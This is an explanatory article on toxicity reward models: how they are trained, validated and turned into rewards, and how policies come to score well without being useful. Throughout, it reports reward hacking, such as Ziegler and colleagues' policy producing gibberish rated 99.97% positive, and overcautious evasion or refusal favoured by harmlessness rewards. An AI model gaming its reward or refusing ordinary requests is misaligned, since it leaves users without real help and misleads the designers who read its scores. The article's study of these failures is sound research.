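# Reward models for a single property such as toxicity, and how they come to score the wrong thing

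## What a single-property reward model is and three ways it can fail

A single-property reward model is a program that gives a text a numerical score for one attribute, such as how toxic or cheerful it is. Developers use the score to change what a language model writes, either by training the model until its outputs score better or by generating several outputs and keeping the one with the best score. Toxicity is the best-studied case. With either method, the language model can score almost perfectly and still be useless to the people who talk to it. This can happen for three reasons, and fixing one may not help with the others.

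### From a score to a trained model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training a model changes these probabilities.

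A scorer is any model or service that gives a text a number for a property, such as toxicity. Most scorers are neural networks trained on human judgements. A scorer becomes a reward model when developers use its scores to steer a language model. The policy is the language model being trained.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes replies to a set of prompts and the reward model scores each one. A learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation, then makes the choices that led to better-than-expected scores more likely and the others less likely. Ziegler and colleagues ran this loop for two million replies. In the basic version, the reward model stays fixed throughout, so the policy can come across the reward model's errors at any point in the run.

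In best-of-n selection, the developer draws n replies to the same prompt, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, so this needs no training, but each answer takes n times as much compute to produce.

With reward as the only goal, the policy could write anything at all that scored well. The usual objective therefore has two terms:

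$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the prompts in the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and the replies that the policy $\pi$ would write to them. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, which is kept frozen. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. For each reply the policy writes, we divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model and take the logarithm. The KL is the average of these logarithms over many replies, and it is zero for an unchanged policy. The designer sets $\beta$, the penalty per unit of KL. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries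 of Reddit posts.

The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the reply, while the software applies the KL penalty token by token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Suppose the starting model gave a word a probability of 0.1 and the policy now gives it 0.4. The logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty for that word is about 0.14, or a seventh of the range if the reward runs from 0 to 1. A high reward can outweigh the penalty for a few such words, but not for a whole reply made of them.

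Best-of-n has no explicit penalty, but its KL distance from the starting model is given by the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, went as far as n = 60,000, a distance of 10. Ziegler and colleagues let their policy for cheerful text move the same distance by reinforcement learning. However, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain, so equal distances do not mean equal optimisation.

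Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty partly to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. The penalty was also part of how they defined the task, since they asked people to judge only the style of a passage and relied on the KL term "to encourage coherence and topicality". The reward model was therefore never trained to reward staying on topic. To the extent that the policy did stay on topic, it was because the starting model usually did and the KL term penalized departures from that model.

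### What researchers have meant by toxicity

Most research on toxic text has used the definition of toxicity from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary: "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". From 2017 Jigsaw offered a free scoring service, Perspective API, which returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. It also scores insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity separately, according to Perspective API's *How it Works*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the service and call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity.

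Perspective API will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its definition of toxicity will stay in use because researchers now paste it into instructions for language models that label comments, as in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026).

The definition combines a judgement about manner (rude, disrespectful, unreasonable) with a prediction about the reader (likely to leave). It does not cover truth, usefulness or relevance. That is reasonable in a tool for comment moderators, who want to catch abuse and are not concerned with whether a comment answers a question.

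### Why designers score one property at a time

Training a reward model for a single property can take relatively few labels. Ziegler and colleagues used only 5,000 human comparisons to make text more cheerful or more descriptive, against 60,000 for summarisation, where a good output needs several properties at once. For toxicity, a designer may need no new labels at all. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used one minus the toxicity score from Perspective, which had already been trained on millions of human annotations, as their reward.

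People also agree more when the question is narrow. In a separate experiment on long answers to factual questions, Wu and colleagues asked workers both to mark specific faults, such as irrelevance or a false statement, and to choose between whole answers. The workers agreed with one another more on the faults, though both tasks took about six minutes per question. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, took the idea further with Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue system. They wrote 23 short rules, such as one against threatening statements, and asked raters about one rule at a time. They avoided "toxicity" as a category because earlier work had found the word too ambiguous.

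Separate scores can also carry separate weights, so a designer who wants more caution and less chattiness can raise one weight and lower another. Wu and colleagues showed that changing the weights changed the resulting model's behaviour. A single model of overall quality has a fixed trade-off built in. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately because, under one combined reward, gains in harmlessness can come at the expense of helpfulness.

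Combining properties may also make a reward model less accurate. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on helpfulness, on harmlessness or on both. On test items that at least one of the specialised models judged correctly, the mixed model was right only about 60% of the time. Even their largest models are small by current standards, so the size of the gap may differ in larger models.

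These are good reasons to build a toxicity scorer, but not to use it alone. Wu and colleagues' question-answering system had a separate reward model for relevance, and Sparrow had a rule about staying on topic.

### Mismeasurement, extrapolation and omission

Researchers use two overlapping terms for what goes wrong. Over-optimisation means pushing a score so far that the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised one scores well even on new examples, but the score does not fully match the goal. Reward hacking means gaining reward without delivering what the designer wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shift of probability towards outputs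 that raise the measured reward while lowering the true one.

Both terms describe a symptom, a rising score with falling quality, but not its cause, which a designer has to know before trying to fix it.

A customer writes to a shop to complain that a refund is six weeks late and the staff are idiots, and to ask where the money is. The shop replies using a language model trained only on a toxicity reward, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the text is free of toxicity. Each of the following replies could score close to 1.

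**Mismeasurement.** A reward model can measure something other than the intended property, even on ordinary English and before any optimisation. Suppose the policy answers, "Perhaps a grown-up in your household could help you with the refund form." The sentence is contemptuous but contains no swear words or insulting nouns, so a scorer that has in effect learned to detect abusive vocabulary will pass it.

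*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) used a toxicity classifier as the reward for "harmlessness". The classifier detects toxic language, not compliance with dangerous requests, so polite instructions for a crime would score as harmless. The policy scored 0.999 on harmlessness before training began, which would mean it was almost perfectly safe if the score measured what its name suggests. Gao and colleagues mention a related gap between the labels people give and what those people want, and say their experiments could not capture it.

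**Extrapolation.** A scorer can be right about the texts people usually write and wrong about texts unlike its training examples. Suppose the policy answers, "thank you thank you idiot thank you kindly thank you thank you." The scorer detects "idiot" in any normal sentence, but it was never trained on a string like this one, and the repeated courtesies lower the toxicity score. Optimisation pushes the policy towards high rewards wherever they occur, including on texts for which the scorer had no training examples. Wu and colleagues note that Perspective was trained on comments from online platforms and not on the outputs of the policy they trained, and the same is true of any off-the-shelf scorer.

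Ziegler and colleagues produced an extreme case by removing the KL penalty. Their reward came from a classifier of Amazon reviews, and the policy was supposed to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone. Instead, it continued three different passages with nearly the same run of disconnected words, full of "easily" and "instantly". The classifier rated this output 99.97% positive.

Whether a score is wrong depends on the property being measured. The review classifier was wrong to rate gibberish as positive, but a toxicity scorer that rated the same string as non-toxic would be correct, because gibberish contains no insult.

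**Omission.** The policy answers: "Thank you so much for getting in touch! Tulips do best in a sunny spot, and we wish you a lovely spring." A perfect toxicity scorer should give this reply full marks, because it is polite and the scorer judges only politeness. A reply that gave the refund date could not score higher. The failure is in the objective, which rewards only the absence of toxicity, so improving the scorer will not fix it.

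If a scorer marked polite but irrelevant replies as toxic, its score would no longer mean what moderators and researchers take it to mean. The definition could cover such replies if read literally, since giving an angry customer gardening advice is arguably "unreasonable" and rather likely to make them leave the discussion. But Perspective couldn't apply that reading in practice, because it scores a text without the conversation around it, and nobody could tell from the reply alone that the question was about a refund.

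A policy may drift towards talking about tulips even if both polite replies score the same. The reward favours neither, and the KL penalty favours whichever the starting model gave a higher probability, so an ideal optimiser would only remove the rude replies. But actual training adjusts weights that all replies share, so it tends to teach habits. A policy that engages with an insulting complaint will occasionally insult the user back, which hardly ever happens if it changes the subject. The habit of changing the subject can therefore raise the average score even when the scorer makes no mistakes.

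In chat assistants, the familiar form of this failure is evasion. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) note in *Constitutional AI* that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless but useless. Their earlier assistant had often refused controversial questions and could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation. They traced this to their crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests.

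A single model can also have more than one of these failures. Tanwar and Atanasova tested their harmlessness-only reward models on pairs of responses, some to requests that should be refused and others to innocent requests that merely sound alarming. The models scored the better response higher 98.67% of the time when refusing was right, but only 5.76% of the time when answering was right. Omission alone would put the second figure near 50%, because a scorer that measured harm accurately and nothing else would have no basis for choosing between a harmless answer and a harmless refusal. The actual figure is far lower, which means the models also mismeasured harmlessness by giving higher scores to refusal itself.

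Human ratings of toxicity alone can help distinguish the three failures. If raters disagree with the model's scores on everyday text, the model is measuring toxicity incorrectly. If they agree with the scores on everyday text but not on the optimised policy's outputs, the model extrapolates badly, and new labels on those outputs should help. If they agree with the scores on both but the replies are still useless, the objective leaves out something that matters.

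The KL penalty protects against some failures better than others. It discourages strange strings, and it discourages changes of subject to the extent that the starting model stayed on topic. It does little to prevent the sneer over the refund form, which is fluent, on topic and quite probable under a model trained on the internet. Gao and colleagues, who used a large reward model in place of human judges, found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from the starting model but did not improve the policy's quality at a given distance, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings.

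The remedy for omission is to add the missing goals to the objective. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model attributes that compete for limited resources. They prove that, in this model, optimising a score based on only some attributes drives the rest to their minimum if the optimisation converges. Including every attribute may still not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same framework and identifies conditions under which an agent whose objective includes every attribute people care about can still lead to catastrophe.

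## How a toxicity reward model is built and validated

When a toxicity reward model measures the wrong thing or extrapolates poorly, the cause is usually a choice the designer made while building it, before anyone trained a policy. The designer defines toxicity, turns the definition into instructions for annotators, chooses texts, combines the annotators' answers into labels, trains a model on those labels and tests it, and a mistake at any of these steps ends up in the reward.

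### Writing the definition and the instructions

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive someone away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to annotators require only one of these two conditions. Annotators could therefore label a rude remark toxic even if nobody would leave over it, or a polite one if it would drive people away. A model trained on those labels learns a broader concept than the one in the public definition.

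The answer options given to raters also affect what the label measures. Jigsaw's raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic" (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*). The usual training label is the fraction of raters who found the comment toxic, so it reflects how many people objected, not how strongly. A comment that all ten raters find mildly rude gets a 1, while a veiled threat that only seven of them notice gets a 0.7. Joh, Li and Hemsley (2025), in *How Growing Toxicity Manifests*, avoided Perspective API because they wanted to measure how severe the toxicity in posts about immigration was, and the service returns a likelihood.

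Annotators also need practice. In *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced their annotators to the definition and to seven types of toxicity, then gave everyone the same 50 trial texts and checked their answers.

### Choosing texts and combining ratings

Civil Comments, a collection of about two million comments from independent English-language news sites, is a common source of texts. The comments date from 2015 to 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). Borkan and colleagues report that 8% of all the comments are toxic, but 28% of those that mention homosexuality are. A model trained on such a sample can learn to treat the word "gay" as evidence of toxicity, and Jigsaw's first public model did so. To correct this, Jigsaw added training comments until toxicity was no more common around such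 words than around others.

Almost 9,000 people rated the comments, usually 3 to 10 for each one, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. If 30% of potential raters would call a comment toxic, the chance that none of its actual raters will is about 34% with three raters (0.7³), but only about 3% with ten. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025), who re-annotated 1,983 posts from another Jigsaw dataset, found that five ratings per text captured meaningful patterns of disagreement and helped separate them from mistakes.

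Collecting more ratings from the same group doesn't help if people outside it would rate the comments differently. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, participants who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment toxic, other things being equal. That would raise a 30% chance of a toxic rating to 41%. Li and colleagues asked 66 Chinese participants aged 13 to 21 to each label 300 texts that adults had judged non-toxic. Together, the participants marked 3,298 texts as toxic.

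The designer then has to turn several annotators' answers into one training target. Majority vote is the simplest method, but it treats a 6–4 split the same as a 10–0 one. Using the fraction of annotators who chose each label preserves the difference. The Dawid–Skene method, which *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) uses for hate speech on TikTok, estimates how reliable each annotator is and how likely each label is to be correct. It updates each estimate using the other until both stop changing, and it gives reliable annotators more weight. However, the method assumes that every text has one true label. If a few annotators consistently recognise an insult that the others miss, the method will tend to rate them as unreliable.

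Another option is to keep each annotator's answers separate. One of the models in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) has a shared network with a separate output for each of 106 annotators, so it can predict who would object to a text as well as how many. This requires many ratings per person, and the paper includes only annotators with at least 50 training posts.

### Classifiers trained with cross-entropy

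The most common design is a classifier. A neural network, often a version of BERT (a language model that reads a whole text at once and does not write), turns the text into a single number $z$, the logit. The sigmoid function converts this into a probability, $p = \sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

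Here $q$ is the label. With majority votes, $q$ is 1 if most raters called the comment toxic and 0 otherwise. With soft labels, $q$ is the fraction of raters who said "toxic". The slope of the loss with respect to $z$ is $p - q$, so training moves the score towards the label and stops when they match. If three out of ten raters object to a comment, a soft label pulls its score towards 0.3, while a majority vote pulls it towards 0, the same target as for a comment that no rater objected to. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where annotators systematically disagree, the spread of their answers is the correct target, and that this explains why soft labels improve calibration.

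A classifier needs many labelled texts but takes little compute to run, which matters in reinforcement learning, where the reward model may have to score millions of replies. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) trained one with about 135 million parameters to check rewritten sentences in 15 languages. *Text Detoxification* (2025) trained a model to rewrite toxic sentences, with a reward that combines a BERT classifier's probability that a sentence is non-toxic and a measure of whether the rewrite keeps the original meaning.

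### Models trained on comparisons

Deciding whether a single comment is toxic is hard, partly because everyone draws the line in a different place. Jigsaw therefore built a competition around pairs of comments, on the grounds that people find it much easier to say which of two is more toxic. The standard way to learn from such answers is the Bradley–Terry model. For a toxicity reward, let $y_w$ be the less toxic reply to a prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the more toxic one. The model gives each a score $r$ and predicts that a rater will prefer $y_w$ with probability

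$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for reward models trained on comparisons. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If the reply that should score higher leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, but if the other reply leads by 2 points, the loss is 2.13.

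The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change any prediction. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) has to set one by requiring the scores to sum to zero. This means a score of 1.3 doesn't show whether a text is toxic. If every pair consists of two replies to the same prompt, there is also no firm basis for comparing scores across prompts, because the data never link one prompt's replies to another's.

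Many random pairs are also uninformative. Jigsaw notes that people often choose at random when both comments are non-toxic. If 8% of comments are toxic, about 85% of random pairs will contain no toxic comment. With many raters per pair, random answers would average out and the model would correctly learn to score the two comments equally, but with one answer per pair it learns an arbitrary order. Designers therefore need to choose pairs in which at least one text is plausibly toxic.

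The judgments can come from a model instead of people. *Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026), which aims to generate toxic text on purpose, has a stronger model rank replies and trains a Bradley–Terry reward model on the resulting pairs. The ranking is based on both toxicity and coherence, so the reward measures a blend of the two.

### Language models with a written policy

A language model that follows instructions can score toxicity without training on toxicity labels. The designer gives the model a definition of toxicity and a text, then asks it to judge the text. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), models trained to follow instructions consistently detected toxicity better than the base models they came from.

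Joh and colleagues asked two small models to rate texts from 1 (benign) to 5 (highly toxic). The correlation with human ratings was 0.77 for GPT-4.1-nano and 0.72 for Gemma3-4B. They chose Gemma3-4B because it cost about a tenth as much, and used it to rate roughly 4.7 million posts for about $20.

A five-point scale makes a coarse reward because many replies will tie. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, get a continuous score by looking at the probabilities behind a yes-or-no answer. They show a safety-trained model a conversation and ask whether it is safe to write the next turn. If $\ell_{\text{no}}$ and $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ are the log-likelihoods of the two answers, the score is

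$$P(\text{no}) = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}} = \sigma(\ell_{\text{no}}-\ell_{\text{yes}})$$

A score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic. This method outperformed the OpenAI and Perspective scoring services by up to 28.4%. However, the score comes from a question about refusal, so a polite conversation on a subject the model avoids could also get a high score.

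Several models released in 2026 are built to judge content against written policies. They are mainly used as guardrails, which filter what goes into and comes out of a chatbot. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter model that takes the content and a written question about a safety concern, and returns one continuous score, which would be suitable as a reward. The model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) accepts a custom policy and can write out its reasoning before the verdict. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which also returns reasoning and a verdict.

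Such a model needs no training labels for a new policy, but the designer still needs a good policy and human ratings to test the model. *ConsisGuard* (2026) warns that incomplete or ambiguous policies can lead to wrong decisions, and *SingGuard* (2026) warns that its model may label a risk as safe if the policy doesn't cover it. If a policy lists only kinds of abuse, the model will pass the reply about tulips.

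The software that reads the verdict can also introduce errors. For one guard model, the evaluation code in *CourtGuard* assumed "safe" if the output was a long analysis without a category code. This fallback is sensible in a benchmark, but if it were used to compute a reward, it would reward the policy for any reply that led the guard model to produce such an output.

Large judges are also slow, but smaller models can use written task descriptions too. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) put task and label descriptions into the input of a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters. Its F1 scores were competitive with those of models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and its throughput was up to 16 times as high.

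### A worked case from 2022

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained a classifier on Civil Comments and used it as the reward model for a small version of GPT-2. Both models are tiny by current standards, but people who build toxicity reward models still face the same choices about labels.

The dataset has 1,804,874 comments, each with the fraction of raters who found it toxic. Faal and colleagues counted the 144,334 comments with a fraction of 0.5 or more as toxic, and the 1,264,764 with a fraction of 0 as non-toxic. They left the remaining 395,776, more than a fifth of the dataset, out of the main task. At least one rater, but fewer than half, had found each of these comments toxic.

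Dropping the ambiguous middle makes the labels cleaner, but it leaves the classifier with no borderline comments to train on and the task with none to test it on. Condescension and sarcasm probably fall in this range more often than swearing does. A policy that learns to stop swearing may well end up writing borderline text, where its reward depends on the classifier's guesses. Soft labels would have kept all of these comments, each with a target between 0 and 0.5.

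Even the non-toxic class has noisy labels, because a comment that 30% of people would object to can easily score exactly 0, as the calculation for three raters shows.

To reduce bias against identity groups, Faal and colleagues added five tasks. In one, the model predicted subtypes of toxicity, such as threats and insults. In the other four, it predicted which genders, religions, races or ethnicities, and sexual orientations a comment mentions, using labels available for 405,130 comments. All six tasks shared a BERT network with 110 million parameters, and each had its own small output layer. Training minimised the sum of the six cross-entropy losses. The model trained for two epochs (passes through the data) on the five added tasks, which are harder, and then for three on all six.

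The idea is that a network trained to recognise mentions of gay people will be less likely to mistake them for toxicity. Summing the losses doesn't guarantee this, because the toxicity layer uses the same shared representation. If mentions of gay people predict toxicity in the training data, the layer can still use them, perhaps more easily than before.

### What validation measures capture and miss

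Accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier when one class is rare. In Faal and colleagues' main task, a classifier that labelled every comment non-toxic would be right 89.8% of the time. They therefore reported precision ($P$, the share of flagged comments that are toxic), recall ($R$, the share of toxic comments that are flagged) and F1, which combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is low if either is low.

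| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity task only | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| All six tasks | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The first classifier misses 289 of every 1,000 toxic comments, and the second misses only 99. But Faal and colleagues gave no results by identity group for the classifier itself, so we can't tell from these figures whether the added tasks reduced its bias.

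These measures also assume that every comment has one correct label. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* relaxes this assumption by counting fractions. If a comment has a 60% probability of being hateful and the classifier flags it, that adds 0.6 to the true positives and 0.4 to the false positives.

A bigger problem for a reward model is that precision, recall and F1 all depend on a threshold, usually 0.5, while a reward has no threshold. If the policy lowers a reply's toxicity score from 0.20 to 0.02, it gains 0.18 in reward, although both scores count as the same correct answer in F1. A classifier can therefore have an excellent F1 and still rank harmless replies by something irrelevant, such as their length.

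The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It also does not measure how the scorer ranks harmless texts against each other or how large the gaps between scores are. Because it averages over all pairs, a bad result for one group can occur despite a high overall figure.

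Borkan and colleagues devised per-group measures to deal with this. They tested Perspective's first toxicity model on 77,000 sentences built from templates. The AUC was 0.98 when all the sentences contained the word "homosexual", so the model separated toxic from non-toxic almost perfectly. The AUC fell to 0.43, worse than chance, when only the non-toxic sentences contained the word. A later version of the model raised the second figure to 0.91.

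Another of their measures compares non-toxic sentences with other non-toxic sentences. The later model's AUC for "bisexual" was almost perfect (0.99, up from 0.97). Yet a non-toxic sentence with that word scored as more toxic than a random non-toxic sentence without it about 91% of the time, up from 85% in the first version. This upward shift in scores is harmless to a moderator with a well-placed threshold, but it slightly penalizes a policy for every mention of bisexual people, and the policy's easiest response is to stop mentioning them. Results by group can reveal this problem only for groups that someone has thought to label.

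A scorer is calibrated if 70% of the texts that it scores at 0.7 are in fact toxic. This can hold for only one mix of texts at a time. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective's scores are normalised to a dataset that is half toxic. If a scorer were perfectly calibrated on such a set, a score of 0.7 would correspond to odds of 2.33. Moving to a population with 8% toxic comments multiplies those odds by 8/92, which lowers the probability that a text scored at 0.7 is toxic to about 17%. Calibration also doesn't show that a scorer can tell toxic texts from non-toxic ones. A program that gave every text in Civil Comments a score of 0.08 would be perfectly calibrated.

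All of these measures use the raters' labels as ground truth. If the test labels come from the same annotation scheme as the training labels, a good result shows what Hartmann and colleagues call fidelity to that scheme, but not whether the scheme captures toxicity.

### From forum comments to model outputs

Faal and colleagues tested a classifier on news-site comments, where it reached an F1 of 0.89, and then used it to score continuations of up to 20 tokens written by GPT-2. The F1 on comments is weak evidence of how well it scored those continuations.

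One reason is that toxic texts become rarer. If about 10% of the test comments were toxic, as in the main task, the figures for the six-task classifier imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.3% of non-toxic comments. If only 1% of a policy's outputs are toxic and the error rates stay the same, precision falls from 89% to 41%, so most flagged outputs are non-toxic. Precision keeps falling as training succeeds, because toxic outputs disappear while false alarms continue. Late in a run, much of the reward still to be gained may come from avoiding whatever sets off false alarms.

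Recall suffers for a different reason. Reinforcement learning does something very close to trying out thousands of phrasings to see which ones a classifier will pass, which most people who comment on news sites don't do. The six-task classifier missed about 10% of toxic comments. Training makes the kinds of toxic phrasing it misses more common and the kinds it catches less common, so the share it misses can rise far above 10% even if the classifier stays the same.

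Cheruvu and colleagues expect even good toxicity classifiers to get worse as toxic language changes, and the newest comments in the Civil Comments data are from 2017.

### What the scorer gets to read

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether people from a certain town are stupid, and it replies, "Every last one of them." The reply is harmless on its own, so a scorer needs the question too in order to detect the insult. In *A Study Towards Contextual Understanding of Toxicity in Online Conversations*, raters judged a higher proportion of texts to be toxic when they could see the context. Context can also make a text seem less toxic, as when "He is a pathetic liar" answers a question about a character in a novel.

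Giving a scorer the prompt helps only if the scorer has learned to use it. Jigsaw says its annotators rate individual comments without any context, and a classifier can't learn from those labels how to use a prompt. To make a scorer take account of the prompt, a designer has to show the prompt to the annotators too, or use a language model with written instructions. The model in *SingGuard*, for example, can assess the user's message, the reply or both together.

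Scoring the customer's message and the shop's reply together creates a new problem. The customer with the late refund called the staff idiots, so the combined text contains an insult even if the reply is polite. If the scorer penalizes that insult, every reply gets a bad score and the reward no longer separates good replies from bad ones. The scorer's instructions need to specify that the score is for the reply alone.

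The designer also has to decide how much of the reply to score at once. A single score for the whole text doesn't show which sentence caused the trouble. Wu and colleagues therefore queried Perspective after every sentence and rewarded the change. If $T(\cdot)$ is the toxicity score of a text, the reward for sentence $j$ is

$$r_j = T(y_1,\ldots,y_{j-1}) - T(y_1,\ldots,y_j)$$

Suppose the toxicity score of a three-sentence reply is 0.10 after the first sentence, 0.60 after the second and 0.45 after the third. If an empty text scores 0 and each sentence's reward is the drop in score after it is added, the rewards are −0.10, −0.50 and +0.15. Rewarding each sentence separately puts most of the penalty on the second, which makes learning faster but requires more queries.

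The three rewards add up to −0.45, the negative of the final score. This is true of any reply, because the intermediate scores cancel out. Scoring the whole reply once, as one minus toxicity, gives 0.55, and this reward is always exactly 1 higher than the sum of the sentence rewards. As long as later rewards count as much as earlier ones, both methods rank complete replies in the same order. Sentence-level scoring gives the policy earlier feedback about what raises the toxicity score, but it does not correct the scorer's errors. In the example, the third sentence received a reward of 0.15 for diluting an insult that is still in the reply.

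Neither method helps with text the scorer never processes. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input. Hartmann and colleagues say its published documentation omits this limit. Every sentence beyond that point has a reward of zero, whatever it contains. The policy Wu and colleagues trained generated at most 48 tokens, which usually fits within the limit, but a chatbot's answer often runs to several paragraphs.

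## Turning a classifier's output into a reward

After validating a classifier, the designer still has to decide how to turn its output into a reward. A classifier computes several numbers before it produces a label, and a policy trained on the wrong one can drift away from low toxicity even if the labels are accurate.

Many classifiers have two outputs, a logit $z_n$ for "non-toxic" (or "neutral") and a logit $z_t$ for "toxic". The probability of the non-toxic label depends on both:

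$$p = \frac{e^{z_n}}{e^{z_n}+e^{z_t}} = \sigma(z_n - z_t)$$

The designer could use $p$, its logarithm, the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = z_n - z_t$, or $z_n$ alone as the reward.

### Probability, logarithm and log-odds

The probability is the easiest to interpret. If the classifier is calibrated on the policy's outputs, the average reward is the share of replies that are non-toxic. But near 0 and 1, the probability hardly changes when $z_n - z_t$ changes. A small rise in $z_n - z_t$ raises $p$ by about a quarter as much at $p = 0.5$, but by only about a thousandth as much at $p = 0.999$. If most replies are already polite, their rewards are almost identical.

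Using the logarithm of $p$ as the reward magnifies differences between low probabilities. Going from 1% to 2% raises the reward as much as going from 50% to 100%, so a few very toxic replies can dominate the average. Near 100%, differences in the reward are about as small as the differences in $p$ itself.

The log-odds have no upper limit. Raising the classifier's probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Ziegler and colleagues used the log-odds of their review classifier as the reward, so text that the classifier rated more positive always received a higher reward.

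These three rewards always rank two texts in the same order, but they can still favour different policies because training maximises the average reward. Suppose one policy's replies all score 0.9, while another's score 0.999 nine times in ten and 0.05 the rest of the time. The average probability is nearly the same for both (0.900 and 0.904). The average logarithm favours the first policy, at −0.11 against −0.30. The average log-odds strongly favour the second, at 5.9 against 2.2, even though it is toxic once in ten replies, because the extra certainty about the nine harmless replies outweighs the bad one.

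### The neutral logit in Hugging Face's guide

Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* is a guide to TRL, the company's library for training language models by reinforcement learning. It describes training three models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, to continue toxic prompts less toxically. These models are small by current standards, and TRL now also supports newer algorithms, but the user still has to supply a reward for each reply.

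The guide's reward comes from a RoBERTa model that Facebook trained to detect hate speech. Hugging Face tried the probability of the "neutral" label, the logarithm of the toxicity score and the raw neutral logit as the reward, and kept the raw logit because training converged more smoothly with it. The guide doesn't mention trying the log-odds.

The difference probably arises because the probability scale flattens near 1. Before any training, this classifier gave the outputs of four small language models average toxicity scores between 0.008 and 0.020, so most replies would have received a probability reward very close to 1, while the raw logit still varies among such replies. But smooth convergence shows only that training raised the reward steadily, not that the reward measured the right property.

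The trouble with using a single logit comes from the way classifiers learn. The cross-entropy loss depends on $p$, and $p$ depends only on the difference between the logits. Adding 10 to both would change neither the loss nor the verdict, and the amount added could be different for every text. We can split the neutral logit into two parts:

$$z_n = \tfrac{1}{2}(z_n - z_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}(z_n + z_t)$$

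The first part is half the log-odds. The second is half the sum of the logits, which the loss leaves free.

Suppose the reward is the classifier's raw logit for neutral. A text with logits of 5 for neutral and 4 for toxic earns a reward of 5, while a text with logits of 3 and −3 earns a reward of 3. But the probability of neutral is 73% for the first text and 99.8% for the second, so training on this reward would favor the text that is more likely to be toxic.

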